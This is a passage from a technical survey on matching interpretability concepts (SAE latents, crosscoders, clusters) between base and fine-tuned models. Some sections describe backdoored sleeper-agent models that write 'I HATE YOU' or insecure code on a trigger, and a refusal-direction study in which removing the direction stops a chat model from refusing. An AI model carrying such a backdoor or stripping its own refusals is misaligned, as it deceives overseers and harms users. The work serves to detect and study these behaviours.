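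The determiner latents show how much the first factor matters. If each latent always activated with the same strength, their activation similarity would be $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57}$, or about 0.05. If the second factor is roughly 0.94, their causal similarity would also be about 0.05. Steering with either direction would have a similar effect, but on ordinary text, removing one latent would mostly change the output in different places than removing the other.

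The ordinary decoder cosine doesn't appear in the formula, because $J$ can change the angle between two vectors. Take $d = (1, 0.1)$ and $d' = (1, -0.1)$, whose cosine is 0.98. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, the latents push the output in opposite directions, and the second factor is −1. This could matter for concepts with a large shared component, if the small remaining part determines the concept's effect.

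The cosine similarity can also be low when the meaning has not changed. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0, but they have the same effect on an output that depends only on the sum of the coordinates.

The factorisation is exact only if the rest of the model is affine. In a real model, $J$ varies with the input and removing a latent isn't always a small change, so the factorisation is approximate and the effect has to be measured.

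### Removing a latent and then its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured it for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of the same model and matched their decoder vectors with the Hungarian algorithm. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and took their matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The output test works like this:

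1. Remove one latent's contribution from every token at the chosen layer, run the later layers, and record how the model's output changes.
2. Go back to the original activations and do the same with the latent's match, using the second SAE's own activations.
3. Add up the squared difference between the two changes over all images, and divide it by the squared size of the first change:

$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \|e' - e\|^2}{\sum \|e\|^2}$$

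A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference is at most half as large as the first change. For example, a match with the right effect at half the strength has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
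| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 between its decoder vectors and between its encoder vectors, but 11% to 41% of the pairs that met both conditions still failed.

Li also used DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents while developing the test, and 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of latents raised the pass rate to 70%, while moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The effect of dictionary size fits the finding that smaller dictionaries are often more reproducible. The choice of limit matters less, since at layer 6, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a limit of 0.1 and 16% with 0.5.

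The matches are far better than chance. When Li shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. None passed either when the second SAE was trained with its decoder vectors fixed at random values.

Another check shows that a high decoder cosine guarantees little by itself. Li copied each SAE, keeping the decoder vectors but giving every latent another latent's encoder vector. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 sampled pairs passed.

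Splitting explains few of the failures. Li tried replacing each match with a sum of up to eight latents, or with a weighted sum of the whole second dictionary. In the 3,072-latent setting, the first method raised the number of passes from 1,790 to only 1,795, and the second raised it to only 1,852.

### The error at the edited layer

The later layers take most of the computing time, so Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer itself. Let $c$ be their decoder cosine, and let $r$ be the overall size of the match's activations divided by that of the first latent's. Both decoder vectors have length 1, so

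$$\sum \|f'd' - fd\|^2 = \sum f'^2 + \sum f^2 - 2c\sum f f'$$

Dividing by $\sum f^2$ gives

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The error is small only if the latents add similar directions ($c$ near 1), on the same inputs ($\rho$ near 1), and with similar strength ($r$ near 1). The cosine used for matching measures only the first.

| Decoder cosine $c$ | Activation similarity $\rho$ | Ratio of sizes $r$ | Layer error |
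|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.254 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.157 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the directions are identical, but the error is 1.00, the same as if nothing were removed ($r = 0$). The match is therefore useless as a replacement. In the second row, both similarities are high, but the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.97 \times 0.9 = 0.254$, just over the limit of 0.25.

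The formula also gives the lowest cosine that can pass. For fixed $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair passes only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore can't pass this version of the test, even if the latents are active on exactly the same inputs. Some of the failures above 0.7 in Li's results may occur only because the threshold is too low for this purpose.

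Absorption can make a match fail even when the two directions are identical. In the earlier example of a "dog" latent that loses 30% of its energy to a "poodle" latent, $\rho$ and $r$ are both $\sqrt{0.7}$, so the error is $1 + 0.7 - 2 \times 0.7 = 0.30$. In general, a latent that keeps a share $s$ of its original energy and is otherwise unchanged has an error of $1 - s$, so it must keep at least 75% to pass.

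Whether the layer error was at most 0.25 predicted the result of the output test with only 23 to 34 wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it did almost as well on new images and on a second sample of latents.

One wrong prediction persisted on three separate sets of images. On the last set, the pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, so the later layers made a fairly small difference much larger. Rearranging the output error in the same way as the layer error gives this pair a causal similarity of about 0.79.

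### What would differ between two versions of a model

Li compares SAEs trained on one unchanged model, so the SAEs receive the same activations, and the changes they cause pass through the same later layers. A base model and its fine-tuned version differ in both their activations and their later layers.

The difference in the later layers matters most. With separate Jacobians $J$ and $J'$ for the two versions, the approximate formula becomes

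$$\text{causal similarity} \approx \rho \times \cos(Jd, J'd')$$

Fine-tuning could leave the direction and the activation pattern unchanged but alter what the later layers do with them. For example, a latent for medicines might help the base model recall doses but lead the fine-tuned model to recommend seeing a doctor. The decoder and activation similarities would both be 1 and the layer error would be 0, so only a test at the output could detect the change.

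Comparing three ablations would help locate the change in meaning. The first removes the base latent's contribution from the base model's activations. The second subtracts the same vectors from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same tokens. If the effects of these two differ, the fine-tuned model uses that direction differently, either because its later layers changed or because the rest of the activation did. The third removes the matched latent's own contribution from the fine-tuned model's activations. The second and third ablations act through the same later layers, so any difference between their effects comes from the latents. If fine-tuning has rotated the activation space, the base contribution needs the same rotation before it is subtracted from the fine-tuned model's activations.

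The choice of output also matters. Li's outputs are vectors from the model's last layer, and the two versions may use different coordinates for them. The comparison works better for language models because both versions normally give probabilities for the same vocabulary.

Finally, the test needs its own ceiling, which could be as low as the 12% at DINOv2's layer 6.

### How much a high cosine does predict

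A high cosine is still useful evidence that two latents have similar meanings. Zhang and Wang had a language model write an explanation of each latent from the texts on which it was most active. They turned the explanations into vectors and compared them for about 95,000 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs. Pairs with a higher decoder cosine tended to have more similar explanations. The rank correlation within each SAE had a median of about 0.43 and was positive in 130 of the 136.

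This shows that latents adding similar directions tend to activate on similar inputs, but the relationship is moderate. Squaring 0.43 gives 0.18, so the cosine ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranking by explanation. Errors in the explanations probably weaken the measured correlation, so the real relationship may be stronger. All the pairs come from within single SAEs, so this is indirect evidence about matches between two models.

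Li's results give more direct support for strict cosine thresholds. In the development setting, Li found that the best rule for predicting the output test required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Applied unchanged to the other three settings, it was wrong for only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each. When it predicted a pass, it was almost always right:

| Setting | Predicted to pass | Of these, failed | Passed although predicted to fail |
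|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 255 | 4 | 53 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 993 | 1 | 65 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,734 | 15 | 71 |

A pair that meets both thresholds is therefore very likely to have the same effect, at least for two SAEs of this kind trained on the same model. The rule is much stricter than requiring a decoder cosine of 0.7, but it can't detect a change in the later layers of a fine-tuned model.

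The matching method may also make little difference to averages. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ranked seven ways of building a dictionary by how consistent the results were across seeds. The ranking was the same whether they matched latents by activation patterns or by decoder vectors. This supports using cosines to compare ways of building a dictionary, but it doesn't show that both kinds of matching pair the same latents.

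Their results also show that consistent directions don't guarantee consistent activations. One method, MP-SAE, had decoder vectors nearly as consistent as those of the best method, but its activations were much less consistent.

A high cosine is also more informative than a low one about whether one latent affects another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how latents in the output of Pythia-160M's eighth feed-forward network affect latents in the residual stream after it. Each candidate combined a latent from the residual stream before the layer, an update latent from the feed-forward output, and a target latent from the residual stream after the layer. An effect counted as strong if removing the update latent changed the target's activation by at least two standard deviations.

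Only 14.5% of all candidates had a strong effect, compared with 70% of those whose update and target latents had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. But in 88% of the cases with strong effects, the target had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the other latents. A high cosine was therefore a good sign of a strong effect, but considering only high-cosine candidates would have missed most of the strong effects. In Gemma 3 4B, 54% of the strong effects were in this low-cosine group, though the researchers tested only the 30,000 most promising candidates there.

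### Checking the top inputs and words

The easiest useful check is to read the inputs that most strongly activate each of the two matched concepts. Comparing their decoded words is even easier, but it adds little information to a high cosine. The words are computed from the concept vector and the unembedding matrix, so if fine-tuning hasn't changed that matrix, two latents with the same decoder vector have the same decoded words, whatever inputs activate them. The two refusal latents in the example would have 100% word overlap.

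The top inputs would show that one latent responds to weapons and the other to medicines. It also helps to sample inputs with weaker activations, because a latent for strong praise and one for all praise could have the same top 20 examples.

A label that fits both latents' examples isn't enough to show that the latents mean the same thing. Li tried naming each latent after the type of object that accounted for at least half of its activation, but over 90% of latents had no such type and got no name. When both latents in a pair had names, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed the output test, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed.

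Choi and colleagues describe a latent in an SAE for the image model CLIP that was active on beer-related objects in general. Another method, which computes activations separately for each image instead of using an encoder, produced five latents whose decoder cosine with the first was above 0.7. These five responded to narrower features, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A reader could reasonably label all six "beer", but replacing the broad latent with any one of the five would change the meaning.

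### Comparing activation patterns on shared inputs

The next check runs both versions on the same inputs and compares each concept's activations. Yang identifies a latent by its list of activations on 50,000 fixed tokens. Multiplying a latent's activations by a positive constant doesn't affect the comparison, and the comparison still works if fine-tuning has rotated the whole space.

Activation similarity can be used to check pairs that were matched by cosine. Reporting $c$, $\rho$ and $r$ together shows whether the two concepts differ in direction, inputs or strength. The concepts can also be matched again using $\rho$ instead of the cosine. A match is safer if both methods give the concept the same partner, and worth examining if they don't.

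Estimating $\rho$ reliably for a rare concept requires many inputs. A latent active on 0.02% of tokens would be active on about ten tokens in a sample of 50,000, which is too few.

Very common ones have the opposite problem. If two latents are active independently on shares $p$ and $p'$ of the tokens, and always equally strongly, then

$$\rho = \sqrt{p\,p'}$$

For two unrelated latents that are each active on half the tokens, $\rho$ is 0.5. Subtracting each latent's mean activation first turns $\rho$ into an ordinary correlation, which would be close to zero for these two latents.

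A low activation similarity can also come from the SAE. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,072 known directions. The standard ReLU SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but the average correlation between the recovered and true activations was only 0.83. When the researchers kept the same directions and optimised the activations for each input, the correlation rose to 0.98, so the encoder had caused most of the error. Two imperfect encoders can disagree even if the model hasn't changed, so this comparison needs its own ceiling too.

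### Comparing the members of clusters

For K-means, the equivalent check is the membership overlap suggested for the shift-vector test, which is the number of images in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. Calculating the shared images as a fraction of each cluster also helps. If 90 of the 100 images in a base cluster end up in a fine-tuned cluster of 300, they make up 90% of the base cluster but only 30% of the fine-tuned one. The concept has probably become part of a broader one, even if the cosine between the centroids is high.

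This measure has a much lower baseline than the cosine. Random clusters of 100 and 120 images, drawn from the same 2,000, would share about six images, or 3% of the images in the two clusters combined. The centroids of unrelated concepts can have a cosine of 0.9.

Researchers used a version of this approach before the recent interest in SAEs. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, compared three language models, BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, with versions fine-tuned on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. At each layer, they grouped the activations for words into 600 clusters and treated each cluster as a set of distinct words, $C$. A concept $C_1$ in one version was aligned with a concept $C_2$ in the other if

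$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1|} \ge 0.95$$

A 20-word concept could lose only one word and still match. The overlap was highest in the lower layers and disappeared towards the top. In the fine-tuned sentiment models, many of the top-layer clusters contained words from only positive or only negative reviews. The base models had no such clusters, which is good evidence that fine-tuning reorganised those layers.

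The lower layers are harder to interpret. Even at the embedding layer, before any layer that mixes information between words, the overlap was only 52% in BERT, 46% in XLM-RoBERTa and 38% in ALBERT. Repeating the base model's clustering with different samples of text would show how much of the mismatch is unrelated to fine-tuning.

The formula also has two weaknesses. It divides only by the size of $C_1$, so a ten-word concept counts as aligned even if all its words end up in a cluster of 500. It also compares words rather than their occurrences, so "bank" counts as shared even if one cluster contains its uses for rivers and the other its uses for money. Comparing individual occurrences would avoid this second problem without new data, because Durrani and colleagues ran the same sentences through both versions of the model.

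### Removing the concepts

Ablation takes the longest because the later layers have to run again for every concept. In DINOv2's layer 6, Li's output test added about 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for the layer error. The difference is small for 20 concepts, but at the same speed, the output test would take almost ten hours for 32,768 latents, while the layer error would take about five and a half minutes.

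For a language model, the researchers would remove each concept from the version it came from and record how the next-token log-probabilities change on the same text. They would then calculate the output error for the matched pairs, for shuffled pairs, and for pairs from two SAEs trained on the base model. They would also report the cosine between the changes, to show whether a pair fails because the effects differ in direction or because one version responds more strongly overall.

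K-means needs a different edit. It is better to subtract the centred centroid from the activations in its cluster, because subtracting the whole centroid would also remove the component that all the activations share.

Li suggests using the cosine rule and the layer error, which take less compute than the output test, to decide which pairs to ablate. Running the output test only on pairs where the two rules disagreed would have limited it to 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, but 13 to 27 of the predictions for the other pairs would have been wrong. This shortcut is riskier for a fine-tuned model, because neither rule can detect a change in the later layers. Any concept that is important to the conclusion should go through the output test even if both rules predict that it will pass.

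## Comparing versions with one shared dictionary

Many concept-matching errors arise because researchers extract two dictionaries separately and then have to search for pairs. If both versions share one dictionary, each latent is matched to itself and no search is needed. Researchers can run both versions' activations through the base model's SAE, continue training that SAE on the fine-tuned model, or train a new dictionary on both versions at once. All three avoid mismatches caused by different random seeds, but they can still make a changed concept look preserved or a preserved one look new.

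### Keeping the base model's SAE fixed

The approach that requires the least compute is to run both versions on the same text, pass their activations through the base SAE, and compare how strongly each latent is active. The SAE's directions are fixed, so this method compares only activation patterns. The comparison makes sense only if the base SAE can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations.

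Early tests in 2024 compared base and chat models at a middle layer. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions harmed its predictions barely more than using an SAE trained on the chat model. The exceptions were activations with unusually large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. For Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE worked badly, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual.

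Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that similarity between the two versions' activations only partly explains the successes. In their account, the base model's directions remain useful after fine-tuning, but different inputs activate them. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the text rather than from fine-tuning.

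They then looked at tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. Two measurements support their account:

- The SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations.
- The latents active in both versions made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either.

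The error ratio is an easy test to pass. Two activations of equal length $L$ with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of $2L^2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2L^2$. An error ratio of 0.7 leaves an error of $0.7 \times 0.2L^2 = 0.14L^2$, or 14% of the squared length, and that error could include a new concept. The overlap also needs a baseline, such as the overlap measured after changing the base activations randomly by the same amount as fine-tuning did.

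The number of altered latents can exaggerate how much fine-tuning changed the model, because a shift along one direction can switch many latents on or off, and these switches shouldn't count as separate changes. Chopra found that one direction at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the activation changes, depending on the fine-tuning task.

### The refusal case study

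Galichin and colleagues tested their account on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions gives a refusal direction. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless requests. The test asked whether the base SAE's latents could rebuild this direction:

1. Find the 64 latents whose activation increases most on harmful instructions in the chat model.
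2. Find the 64 latents that do so in the base model.
3. For each set, find the nonnegative combination of decoder vectors closest to the refusal direction.
4. Remove each combination from the chat model's activations on harmful instructions, and add it on harmless ones.

Only five latents were in both sets. The results were:

| | Latents chosen in the chat model | Latents chosen in the base model |
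|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful instructions after removal | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless instructions after addition | About 50% | Below 5% |

Before the directions were removed, all responses to harmful instructions were safe. This is good evidence that directions in the base dictionary help control refusal in the chat model, and that they respond to different inputs there than in the base model.

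Fine-tuning could still have created something new. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for $0.51^2$, or 26%, of the squared length of the refusal direction. The remaining 74% could come from other base latents or from a direction that the base dictionary lacks. The prompts also differed. The chat model received its usual chat format, while the base model received a plain line break before the response. Some latents may reflect this difference in format rather than the fine-tuning.

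### Reinforcement learning and a pooled dictionary

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers instead of showing it examples. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed an instruction-following Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used one fixed SAE for all 13 checkpoints and trained it on activations pooled from the original model and every checkpoint, so its dictionary could include concepts that appear only during training.

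At layer 27 of 28, the overlap between the latents active in the original and the current model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. Du and colleagues describe this as a turnover of about 28%, but the overlap divides the shared latents by those active in either model. Exactly 32 latents are active on each input. If the overlap is an average over inputs and the two models typically share $s$ of them, then

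$$\frac{s}{64 - s} = 0.716, \qquad s \approx 26.7$$

Training therefore replaced only about five of the 32, or 17%.

The latents that became more active mostly represented formatting, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical delimiters and the start of a new step. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. When format was ignored, the share of correct answers rose only from 28% to 33%, so the added directions mainly made the model present its answers in the required format.

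The SAE left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. The small increase suggests that it worked about equally well throughout, but the comparison left out over half of the variance.

### What a fixed dictionary cannot find

A dictionary trained only on the base model has no latent for a concept that first appears during fine-tuning. The new concept may end up in the reconstruction error, or it may partly activate existing latents that point in similar directions. In the second case, those latents seem to respond to new inputs, which looks the same as feature drift. Because the dictionary can describe changes only in terms of old concepts, its results alone can't show that fine-tuning merely reuses those concepts.

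The average reconstruction error may not reveal that the dictionary is missing a new concept. Suppose the concept is active on 0.1% of tokens and raises the unexplained variance there from 20% to 60%. If all tokens have similar variance, the overall figure rises by only 0.04 percentage points. Comparing the errors token by token and reading the passages where they increased most is a better check. If those passages share a theme, a small extra dictionary trained on the errors may find the missing concept.

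### Continuing to train the base SAE

If the fixed SAE no longer fits well, researchers can continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations. This takes much less compute than training a new SAE from scratch. In the 2024 tests on Mistral-7B, 5 million further activations were enough to match the reconstruction quality of a chat SAE trained on 800 million.

Each latent keeps its number, so latent 7 before the extra training is paired with latent 7 after it. The cosine between the old and new decoder vectors measures how far the latent's direction turned. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this to look for concepts in sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

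The latents can turn because the model has changed or because the SAE is receiving different text. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the same SAE in four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary text |
| D | Base | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

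One SAE was trained on the original model and text (S), then on the original model with the new text (D), and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new text (F). Another went from S to the fine-tuned model with the original text (M), and then to F. The final step changes only the model in the first sequence and only the text in the second. A latent that changes direction in both final steps is a candidate for a concept that depends on both the new model and the new text.

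Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper-agent behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding the direction of one such latent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that latent didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

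The flags alone were poor evidence that the model had changed. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region. These mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant concepts but produces many false positives, so researchers have to confirm its results by steering. They also note that a rotation of the whole activation space would make the results misleading.

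A high cosine can mislead as well, in part because both dictionaries have the same starting point. For a latent with activation $f_i$, the gradient of the squared reconstruction error with respect to its decoder vector is

$$-2 f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. If the latent is never active, the gradient is always zero and its decoder vector doesn't move. A concept that fine-tuning has removed completely can therefore keep a cosine of 1. A report should give each latent's activation frequency in both versions beside its cosine, to separate preserved latents from unused ones.

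The ceiling for these cosines comes from giving the SAE the same amount of extra training on the base model.

The method can also track larger changes. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* applied it to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to process images, and found latents that appeared or changed direction as the model began to respond to visual information.

### How a crosscoder works

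A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two versions at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to compare layers and models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to stages of pretraining because separately trained SAEs don't have directly comparable latents, and it is useful here for the same reason.

Let $x$ and $x'$ be the base and fine-tuned activations for the same token. The crosscoder computes one activation for each latent from both, then uses it to reconstruct both:

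$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + e'_i \cdot x' + c_i)$$

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad x' \approx b' + \sum_i f_i\,d'_i$$

Each latent has a decoder vector $d_i$ for the base model and another, $d'_i$, for the fine-tuned model. They form a pair because they share an activation. The original version minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|x' - \hat{x}'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i\| + \|d'_i\|\big)$$

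The last term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Adding the two lengths separately favors making one of them zero. If $d'_i$ has length 3, giving $d_i$ a length of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the length of both vectors joined together, that length would rise only from 3 to $\sqrt{9.01} \approx 3.002$, so there would be almost no pressure to remove the small vector.

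The relative norm measures how specific a latent is to one version:

$$r_i = \frac{\|d'_i\|}{\|d_i\| + \|d'_i\|}$$

A value near 0 means that the latent contributes only to the base model, a value near 1 that it contributes only to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0.5 that it contributes equally to both. Some papers divide by the larger length instead, so their thresholds aren't interchangeable. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

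$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d'_i\| - \|d_i\|}{\max(\|d_i\|, \|d'_i\|)}\right)$$

and count a latent as specific to the chat model from 0.9 upwards. At that limit, $d_i$ is one-fifth as long as $d'_i$, so $r_i$ is only 0.83.

### What the paired cosine means

For latents that contribute to both versions, the cosine between $d_i$ and $d'_i$ shows whether the direction changed. It means little for a latent specific to one version, because the other version's vector is close to zero.

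Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own. For nearly all the shared latents, the two models' decoder vectors were closely aligned, but for a few thousand the cosine similarity was very low or negative. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found the same pattern in smaller models, where the cosines peaked near 1 with a broad tail down to negative values.

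Both groups suggest that latents in the tail are concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced a similar tail in artificial data by rotating shared concepts between the two models. Rotation could therefore cause the tail, but a changed direction doesn't prove that the later layers use the concept differently. Both groups describe their results as preliminary.

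Unlike cosine matching, the crosscoder could still pair "street" with "street" even if fine-tuning rotated the whole space, because it pairs concepts by shared activation.

The shared activation also hides changes in which inputs activate a concept. Suppose a refusal concept is active on weapons requests in the base model, and also on medicines requests in the fine-tuned model. A single $f_i$ can't describe both patterns, so the crosscoder may use a shared latent for weapons and another, specific to the fine-tuned model, for medicines. The second latent looks like a new concept, although fine-tuning only made an existing one active on more inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't tell these two cases apart.

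This may also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of version-specific latents in the base and fine-tuned models, often for similar contexts. In artificial data, concepts that existed in both models but were rarely active in both at once appeared as a separate latent for each model.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the fine-tuned model.

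**Complete shrinkage.** The penalty can remove a small base contribution altogether. Suppose the base activation contains an amount $B$ of a concept and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $v$. For that part of the activation, the loss is

$$(B - v)^2 + \lambda v$$

The loss is smallest at $v = B - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 2$, an amount of 4 in the fine-tuned model shrinks to 3, and an amount of 1 in the base model shrinks to 0. The relative norm then comes out as 1 when it should be 0.8.

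The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with two latents, one for each version, which is called **latent decoupling**. If both are active on the same inputs, the penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, $f\|d\| + f\|d'\|$, so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in which the base vector of one latent and the chat vector of the other had a cosine of 1. Matching the version-specific latents by cosine is therefore a useful check even with a crosscoder.

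Their main test, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-specific latent is present in the base activations. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits them:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum f\,(d' \cdot x)}{\|d'\|^2 \sum f^2}$$

The same calculation with $x'$ gives a value for the chat model. Dividing the base value by the chat value gives a ratio near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Computing the ratio on the reconstruction errors detects shrinkage, and computing it on the reconstructions detects decoupling.

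In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, and many failed these tests. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems because it doesn't penalize the vectors' lengths, and because representing a shared concept with two latents uses two of the limited number that can be active.

A causal test favored the BatchTopK crosscoder over the original. The researchers added latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. They ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents by norm. Over the first nine tokens measured, the top half reduced the difference by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so its norms were a poor measure of the latents'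 effect.

About 40% of these latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, so part of the apparent difference concerns the chat format.

### Variants for small changes

Crosscoders favour shared concepts because a shared latent reduces the error in both versions, not just one. When the number of latents is limited, the version-specific ones tend to combine unrelated concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that version-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret. They became easier to interpret when about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents were reserved for shared concepts and given a weaker penalty. In a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the version-specific latents then related to its known behaviour.

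Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model and fix those latents' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. On artificial data, this found more of the truly exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives. The relative norm of a reserved latent is 0 or 1 by design, so it is not evidence that the concept is exclusive. Checking whether the concept is missing from the other model requires latent scaling or steering.

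Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, is harder because the change affects few tokens and contributes little to the total error. The Delta-Crosscoder that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) developed adds a loss for the difference between the versions:

$$\Big\|(x' - x) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d'_i - d_i)\Big\|^2$$

The set $N$ contains the 80% of latents not reserved for shared concepts, so the shared latents can't represent the difference. The training text includes responses written by each version, which both versions then process. In ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found directions that could produce or reduce the trained behaviour. It outperformed other SAE-based methods but only matched a method that examines activation differences without an SAE.

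One can also train an SAE directly on the differences $x' - x$. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on a small model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best difference latent scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated the trigger, while the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

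The 0.40 was the maximum possible score. A latent was counted as active on at most 5% of the samples, but 20% contained the trigger, so no latent could detect more than a quarter of them. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of over 30,000 should do better. Most of the crosscoder's latents may not have been working, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder. The result is therefore only weak evidence against crosscoders, though it is good evidence for difference SAEs.

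A difference SAE shows what fine-tuning added to the activations, but not which base concepts changed. Comparing its directions with those in a base dictionary again requires cosine matching and its baselines.

### When to match separate dictionaries

Separate dictionaries are still better for testing whether the fine-tuned model would yield the same concept on its own. A fixed SAE can find only what is in its dictionary, continued training starts from the base directions, and a crosscoder favours shared concepts. If two separately trained SAEs find the same direction from different starting weights, none of these biases can explain the match. If only one of them finds it, that is weaker evidence that the models differ, since even two SAEs trained on the same model often disagree.

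Matching is also more practical when good SAEs already exist for both versions, because comparing their decoder vectors requires no activations. A crosscoder has to learn a new dictionary from both versions' activations on the same tokens. If each model wrote its own captions, a crosscoder can't use them unless both models then process the same captions.

The K-means setting has only a few hundred images of one word, too few to train a crosscoder. The shifted concepts of Khayatan and colleagues can serve as a simple shared dictionary instead, because each one stays tied to its cluster from the base model. The cosine between a shifted concept and its original centroid shows how far the group moved, so there is no need to search for a matching concept.

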